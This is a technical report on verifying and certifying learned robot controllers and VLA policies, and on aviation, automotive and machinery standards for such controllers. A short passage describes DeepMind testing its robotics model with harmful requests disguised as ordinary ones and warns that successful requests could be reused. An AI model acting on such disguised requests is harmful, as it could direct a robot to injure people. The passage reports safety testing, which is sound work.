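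The largest controllers in the 2026 closed-loop comparison had at most a thousand neurons. A network of that size, with five layers of 200 neurons, has 160,000 connections between its layers. GR00T N1.7, a VLA policy listed in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), has about three billion parameters, nearly 19,000 times as many. Tools that check one decision at a time can handle much larger networks than closed-loop tools, but a closed-loop proof has to bound the network again at every step. Many VLA policies also build each movement from random noise in several passes, and their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the image, so bounding ReLU alone isn't enough.

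The instruction given to a robot is another input whose allowed values nobody can list. Google DeepMind tests its models with several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for an earlier robotics model. As with altered images, an attacker could reuse any request that the model failed to resist.

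Advocates of proof address the problem of scale by training networks that a verifier can handle. During training, Shen and Chou add up the widths of the computed reachable sets over all variables and time steps, and penalise the network for a large total. They start with one-step predictions and gradually lengthen them, because the sets would otherwise grow far too large early in training. On 1,000 random starting sets, the resulting models had much smaller reachable sets than ordinary ones and were only slightly less accurate. This is good evidence that a network can be made verifiable without losing much performance, at least when it is small; the one in their speed test had three layers of 96 neurons.

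### No estimate to put in a table

The Markov analysis of TaxiNet worked because the network estimated a heading, which engineers could compare with the true one. A VLA policy outputs a movement instead of an estimate, and many different movements may be equally good. A table with one column for each movement would also be far too large. The simulated humanoid in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) has 29 joints. If each joint could only move forwards, move backwards or stay still, the table would need 3²⁹ columns, or about 69 trillion.

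Advocates of Markov models can respond by dividing the system at a better point. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common humanoid design with three layers: a vision-language model that reasons about the task, a VLA policy that turns its decisions into commands, and a controller that moves the body. *HomeBody* removes the middle layer and lets the vision-language model call skills such as walking somewhere, picking something up or opening a drawer. After each skill, the model receives the result.

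An engineer could count how often each skill succeeds in each situation, and let an adversary choose the order of the skills. Suppose a task needs eight skills and each succeeds 95% of the time. If failures are independent, the robot completes the task with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66. If it notices every failure and can retry each skill once, the probability rises to 0.98. The calculation is the same however many parameters the model has, but it requires a list of situations that captures why skills fail, and fog made that difficult for the three-look robot.

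This kind of design may make a robot less capable. In Toropov's tests with a two-armed robot, the language model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection task when it controlled the movements from what it saw. When it had to choose predefined movements based on text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at a simpler task. The text descriptions, rather than the fixed set of movements, may have caused the lower success rate. HomeBody's model, which works from images, guided a real humanoid through tidying a kitchen it had not seen before.

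### Checking behaviour against written rules

Another approach treats the policy as a black box and checks what the robot does. In the method of Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, a regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to measured quantities such as distance and speed. One rule requires a robot that comes within 0.5 metres of an obstacle to be at least 0.5 metres away again within 50 time steps. Each recorded run gets a score:

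1. At every step, find the greatest distance from the obstacle that the robot reaches in the next 50 steps.
2. Subtract 0.5 metres.
3. Take the lowest result over the whole run.

A negative score means the run broke the rule. The worst run scored −0.23, so the robot stayed within 27 centimetres of an obstacle for 50 steps.

Sakano and colleagues tried this on a controller for the video game *Mario Kart* and one for a small wheeled robot, both trained by reinforcement learning. They scored the runs, changed the training rewards to discourage the violations, retrained the controllers and scored them again:

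| Rule | Runs that obeyed it, before → after | Worst score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Game: keep to the speed limit | 30% → 83% | −12 → −10 |
| Game: return to the track in time | 8% → 99% | −19 → −19 |
| Game: wait to accelerate after a turn | 87% → 95% | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% → 36% | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal in time | 18% → 54% | −1.66 → −0.88 |
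| Robot: don't linger near obstacles | 45% → 67% | −0.23 → −0.22 |

These figures give an average gain of 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues state 43.8, apparently because they counted the gain for sharp turns as 53 points instead of 27. For most rules, retraining made violations rarer but left the worst one about as bad as before, which an average success rate would not have shown.

The wheeled robot's policy is far simpler than a VLA policy. It reads 24 laser distances and the direction and distance to its goal, then picks one of five turning speeds. ROVER needs only recorded runs, so the network's size is no obstacle. But someone has to measure the quantities in the rules, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the result covers only the runs in the sample. Sakano and colleagues don't try to cover every situation or find rare events. Even the best result, 99 of 100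 runs without a violation, is compatible with a violation rate of up to 5.4%.

### What a success count supports

Artificial Analysis tested language models that control the simulated humanoid by writing and running code. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ten for each of ten tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 71% for its success rate. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, but it never got all the laundry into the washing machine. The interval therefore applies to a robot that is given these ten tasks equally often. For laundry alone, the relevant result is 0 successes in 10 attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 31%.

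Even those ten attempts may not be fully independent. The model practised each task five times, wrote notes and code, and began every scored attempt with a copy of those files. A mistake in the notes could spoil all ten attempts, and another round of practice might have produced better notes. Testers would have to repeat the practice as well to measure how much the results vary from one round to another.

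Researchers often run only a few trials on real robots. *HAF-VLA* (2026) reports results with confidence intervals for ten runs per task on a real humanoid. Three successes in ten runs give a confidence interval of 11% to 60% for the success rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may also be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or one continuous session. It cites an audit of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, in which many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

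*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a VLA model of the same name. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid using the model picked metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, while a second model kept track of the work. Google DeepMind gave a more impressive success rate, 96%, but according to 凤凰网科技 it did not give the number of trials. The interval would run from 0.80 to 0.999 if the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, and from 0.90 to 0.99 if it succeeded in 96 of 100.

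At a 96% success rate, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.96¹⁰ = 0.66 if failures are independent, and anywhere from 0.60 to 0.96 if they aren't. Clustered failures raise this chance because a single failure spoils a sequence of ten, so failures that come together spoil fewer sequences. For the three-look robot, clustered misses made collisions more likely because a collision required three misses together. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that small errors grow into failures over long tasks and that larger models alone are unlikely to solve this. A task of 100 independent steps needs 99.9% reliability at each step to succeed 90% of the time.

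The 96% also applies to only one task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the same model succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox, 75% at taking down a hanging cup and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These rates all measure reliability, so a dropped bracket and a blow to a worker's hand could each count as one failure.

### When to stop testing

Robot trials are slow, so engineers would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But an engineer who runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of finding a difference when none exists.

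A sequential test allows for repeated checks. One way to build such a test uses the same argument as the certificate for the robot on the platform. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a policy succeeds more than 90% of the time:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After a success, multiply the score by 0.98/0.90 = 1.089. After a failure, multiply it by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2.
3. If the true success rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.90 × 1.089 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 1. If the rate is lower, so is the average.
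4. The score of an inadequate policy therefore never rises on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

The engineer can check the score after every trial and stop when it reaches 20. That takes 36 successes in a row, compared with 29 for a test whose length is fixed in advance. A single failure raises the number of successes needed by 19. The rule still assumes that no trial affects the next and that conditions stay the same.

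*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a more refined sequential test for comparing two policies. It adapts the number of trials to the difficulty of the comparison. *Physical AI* describes a test of this kind that works with 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer for the same reliability. Such a test helps a developer choose between two versions, but it doesn't bound the failure rate of either. A policy that succeeds only 55% of the time can still be significantly better than one that succeeds 45% of the time.

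### A verified layer around the policy

To deal with the problem of scale, the sceptics propose putting a verified layer around the policy. This layer needs to model only the variables in the safety property. However large the policy is, a layer that stops an arm from hitting a person at speed may need only two variables, the distance between them and how fast it is shrinking.

This approach suits some properties better than others. Joint sensors measure an arm's position without a camera, so a layer can enforce limits on speed and reach. Keeping the arm away from people, however, requires perception. To check that the robot has picked the right bracket, the layer would have to do much of the task itself. Stopping safely is also harder for a humanoid, which falls over if it cuts its motors in mid-step, than for a wheeled robot, which can brake.

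*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) tested, in 2,064 executions, whether a safety layer for VLA policies works better when it uses feedback from the robot's execution. The researchers fixed the order of their tests beforehand. The first required that feedback not lower the success rate by more than five percentage points, and it passed, with a rate of 55.7% against 55.1% without feedback. The second required feedback to reduce a measure of unsafe behaviour. The average fell from 4.03 to 3.64, but the 95% interval for the change, −1.21 to +0.28, included zero, so the researchers stopped testing and did not claim an improvement. A comparison with the policy's unfiltered choices looked better, with an interval entirely below zero, but under their plan they could report it only as a descriptive result.

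Blocking unsafe actions one at a time may not be enough to make a whole task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents, found only one study that had directly measured the effect on whole tasks. In that study, intercepting up to 94% of unsafe actions did not lead to safe completion of the tasks. This can happen because misses accumulate. If a policy attempts 20 unsafe actions during a task and the layer catches each with an independent probability of 0.94, it catches all of them only 29% of the time. The braking monitor avoids this problem because it allows for the worst possible command instead of trying to recognise dangerous ones.

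## What certification accepts as evidence

Verification means checking whether a model of a robot meets a property. In certification, an authority judges an argument from the maker to decide whether people may use the robot. In this argument, often called a safety case, the maker divides a broad claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. A computed probability or a proof is one item of evidence, alongside test records, design reviews and operator instructions.

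The amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could do. In aviation, software levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those with no effect on safety.

### When a proof can replace a test

Most makers of airborne software follow the standard DO-178C. They have to show that each program meets its written requirements, but they don't have to give the software a failure rate, even if the system around it needs one. A supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some tests with formal verification, and NASA notes that they don't have to justify formal methods as an alternative. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognises DO-178C and its supplements in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), but doesn't let anyone use a supplement on its own.

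Airbus had already replaced some tests of critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M with proofs, as Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe:

1. An engineer states formally what each function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs.
2. An engineer writes the function in the programming language C.
3. A proof tool checks that the code gives the guaranteed output for every allowed input.

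This took less effort than testing each function, partly because it made the software easier to maintain. But Airbus still had to check that the proved properties held in the machine code, and to test how the parts worked together on real hardware. Engineers who use DO-333 must also justify every assumption behind a proof, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. Moy and Ledinot add that formal methods can't find every missing requirement. The racing car's reflective walls were a similar omission.

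For a camera network, the process fails at the first step because nobody can write a formula for the correct output. Engineers normally find gaps in their software tests by measuring coverage, the share of a program that the tests exercise, but this also works poorly for networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

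### Learned components in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for learned components in March 2024. The agency asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the difference between a network's error rate during development and its error rate in operation. Under such a bound, the difference is less than ε with probability above 1 − δ over the possible data sets.

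One formula in the guidance gives

ε = √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that networks of this design could label in every possible way. With 180,000 training images, a VC dimension of 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 24 percentage points. A network with 1% errors in training could therefore have 25% in operation. Reducing the limit to one point would take about 250 million images.

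EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a separate test set instead. A standard test-set bound needs only about 15,000 independent images for the same one-point limit, whatever the size of the network. But both calculations assume that the images come from the conditions the aircraft will meet.

Applicants must therefore also show that their data are complete and representative. One suggested method divides the allowed conditions into boxes and counts the examples in each. Ten conditions, such as altitude and time of day, with five ranges each would give 5¹⁰ boxes, or nearly 10 million.

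EASA considers formal methods promising for showing that a network still works in adverse conditions, but finds current methods limited to "local evaluations". For example, these methods can show that small changes to one image don't change the network's output, but not that the network recognises every runway. Applicants must also confirm that the network doesn't learn during operation, which would rule out the self-retraining robot that Fan and Lin simulated.

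These are not yet binding rules. EASA proposed its first regulations on AI in November 2025, and according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it had not yet responded to the public comments as of September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released for comment a new version of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. In the meantime, the agency handles individual projects through special conditions.

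Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aircraft. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The planned first edition covers only levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for more critical functions. EASA has also said it will not initially accept learned components at levels A and B.

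The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. It is concerned that the joint standard focuses on how engineers develop a network rather than on the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects evidence about the finished network's average error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how well the data cover the allowed inputs. A confusion matrix with intervals could supply part of the evidence about average error, and a local proof could supply part of the evidence about sensitivity.

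The maker still has to monitor the system after approval. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, shifts in the data and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service.

### Road vehicles and industrial robots

Many safety standards were written to address equipment failures, but a neural network that processes a car's camera images can miss a pedestrian in fog even when every part of the car is working as designed. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that ISO 21448 addresses such hazards, which come from limited performance or an incomplete specification. Under this standard, developers look for dangerous situations, including ones not yet known, and set their own criteria for acceptable remaining risk.

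ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, but leaves the choice of evidence to the developer.

The new EU Machinery Regulation is due to apply to industrial robots from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess any component that performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Makers could dispute whether this wording covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots and was revised in 2025, has no separate process for learned components.

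| Regime | Failure rate | Proof in place of tests | Learned components | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | None for software | Allowed for some tests | No special provisions | Changes need new verification |
| EASA's 2024 guidance | Bound on the error in operation | Promising for robustness, but only local so far | Main subject | Recording and monitoring |
| ISO 21448 | Developer sets the target | No general rule | Brief guidance | Field monitoring |
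| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer sets the target | Can support the argument | Main subject | Monitoring and updates |
| UL 4600 | No fixed rate | Can support the safety case | Covered | Safety indicators from operation |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No fixed rate | No general rule | Outside assessment for some safety functions | Makers must enable logs of safety decisions |
| ISO 10218 | For the hardware behind safety functions | No general rule | No special provisions | No rule on learned performance |

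The failure rates required of industrial robots cover random hardware faults, not recognition errors by a neural network. A typical safety function has to meet "performance level d", which means between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. A person-detection system with reliable electronics could meet this level even if its network failed to recognise somebody kneeling.

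Bensalem and colleagues show how to put a network's errors on a similar scale. If engineers weight each input by how often it occurs in operation, the network's error rate equals the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics. A network that fails on 5% of demands would fall into the weakest of the standard's four bands, which runs from 1% to 10%. Engineers need to know how often each kind of input occurs, as they do with Markov models.

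### A safety argument for a runway camera

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for a hypothetical aircraft that steers itself along the runway after landing. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. The researchers assumed level A, the most critical, to test their method on a hard case.

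Their argument has to establish three properties:

- Intent: the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want from the component.
- Correctness: the component meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: nothing else in the component has an unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is hard to show because engineers can't trace particular neurons to particular requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore require engineers to identify every way the component could contribute to a hazard, and to deal with each one in the component or in the equipment that uses its output. For example, the flight computer must announce a failure if the three position estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

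That rule would not catch three networks that agree on a wrong position. The example network's squared error was four to six times as large at night as in other conditions. If all three networks had learned from the same images, darkness could cause the same error in each. The researchers concede that it is hard to prove that every possible failure has been found, and they let engineers choose the evidence for each part of the argument.

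### One collision in a million approaches

The maker of the braking car could make the same kind of argument. Suppose it claims that "the vehicle collides in at most one of a million approaches". It might divide that risk into three parts (the numbers are invented): 0.5 collisions per million approaches for missed obstacles in permitted conditions, 0.2 for driving in conditions the design excludes, and 0.3 for faults in the brakes and other hardware.

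**Operating conditions.** The maker has to say which roads, speeds, obstacles and weather the claim covers. Suppose the claim excludes fog, but the car encounters fog in one approach in 1,000 and would collide in one in 100 of those. That is ten collisions per million approaches, ten times the limit. To reduce this to 0.2 per million, the car has to recognise the fog and stop safely in 98% of these cases.

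**Representative data.** Suppose the maker claims that the network fails to report an obstacle in time in at most one approach in 2,000. To support this claim at 97.5% confidence, the maker needs about 7,400 independent approaches without such a failure, covering the permitted conditions in the proportions in which they occur in use.

The model is valid only if its braking distances, delays and runs of missed detections match recordings from the real car. A model checker or proof tool does not test whether they match.

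A radar-based backup brakes if the network misses the obstacle. If the network misses it in at most one in 2,000 approaches, and the backup fails in at most one in 1,000 of those cases, the computed bound on both failing is 1/2,000 × 1/1,000, or 0.5 per million approaches. An interval Markov model can extend this calculation to a more realistic system. A worst-case proof can show that the backup always stops the car in time if its distance measurement is wrong by no more than 2 metres.

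The figure of one in 1,000 is the hardest to justify, because it applies only to approaches in which the network has already failed. To show it with 97.5% confidence, the maker needs about 3,700 such approaches without a backup failure. Since the network fails at most once in 2,000 approaches, the maker would have to drive at least 7.4 million approaches to collect them on the road. Testing both systems together would take the same number, so splitting the claim does not reduce the driving needed. The maker could instead switch the network off and stage 3,700 approaches, but the weather and obstacles would have to resemble those that make the network fail.

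**Runtime monitoring.** The car has to detect excluded conditions and hand over to the backup in time. After release, the maker also has to notice if the network gets worse. If its failure rate doubles from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, the expected number of failures in 30,000 approaches rises from 15 to 30. An alarm at 23 failures would detect the doubling about 92% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed.

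| Step | Markov model supports | Worst-case proof supports | Neither supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | – | – | The choice of conditions and how often the car leaves them |
| Representative data | – | – | The match between test approaches and real ones |
| Model validity | – | – | The match between the model and the car |
| Computed bound | The collision probability, given the failure rates | Stopping in time, given the limit on distance errors | How often the network and backup fail together |
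| Runtime monitoring | The failure rate at which the claim no longer holds | The latest moment for the backup to take over | Reliable detection of fog and of missed obstacles |

### What authorities have approved

The clearest documented case is a small network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot, made by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded it in an approved "issue paper", a document for resolving new certification questions. Collins described the network, its operating conditions and its training data, and supplied test results on its accuracy and reliability. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that the company worked with the FAA for more than a year and chose a familiar function to try out the certification process.

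The network, which is not part of a robot, only gives advice at level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow it. It also replaces a conventional algorithm, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any input, which they can't do for a camera image.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but there seems to be no public record of an authority approving a robot's learned component based on a Markov model or a proof about its network. Waymo's taxis use learned components on public roads, but US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and Waymo itself decides when to release new software.
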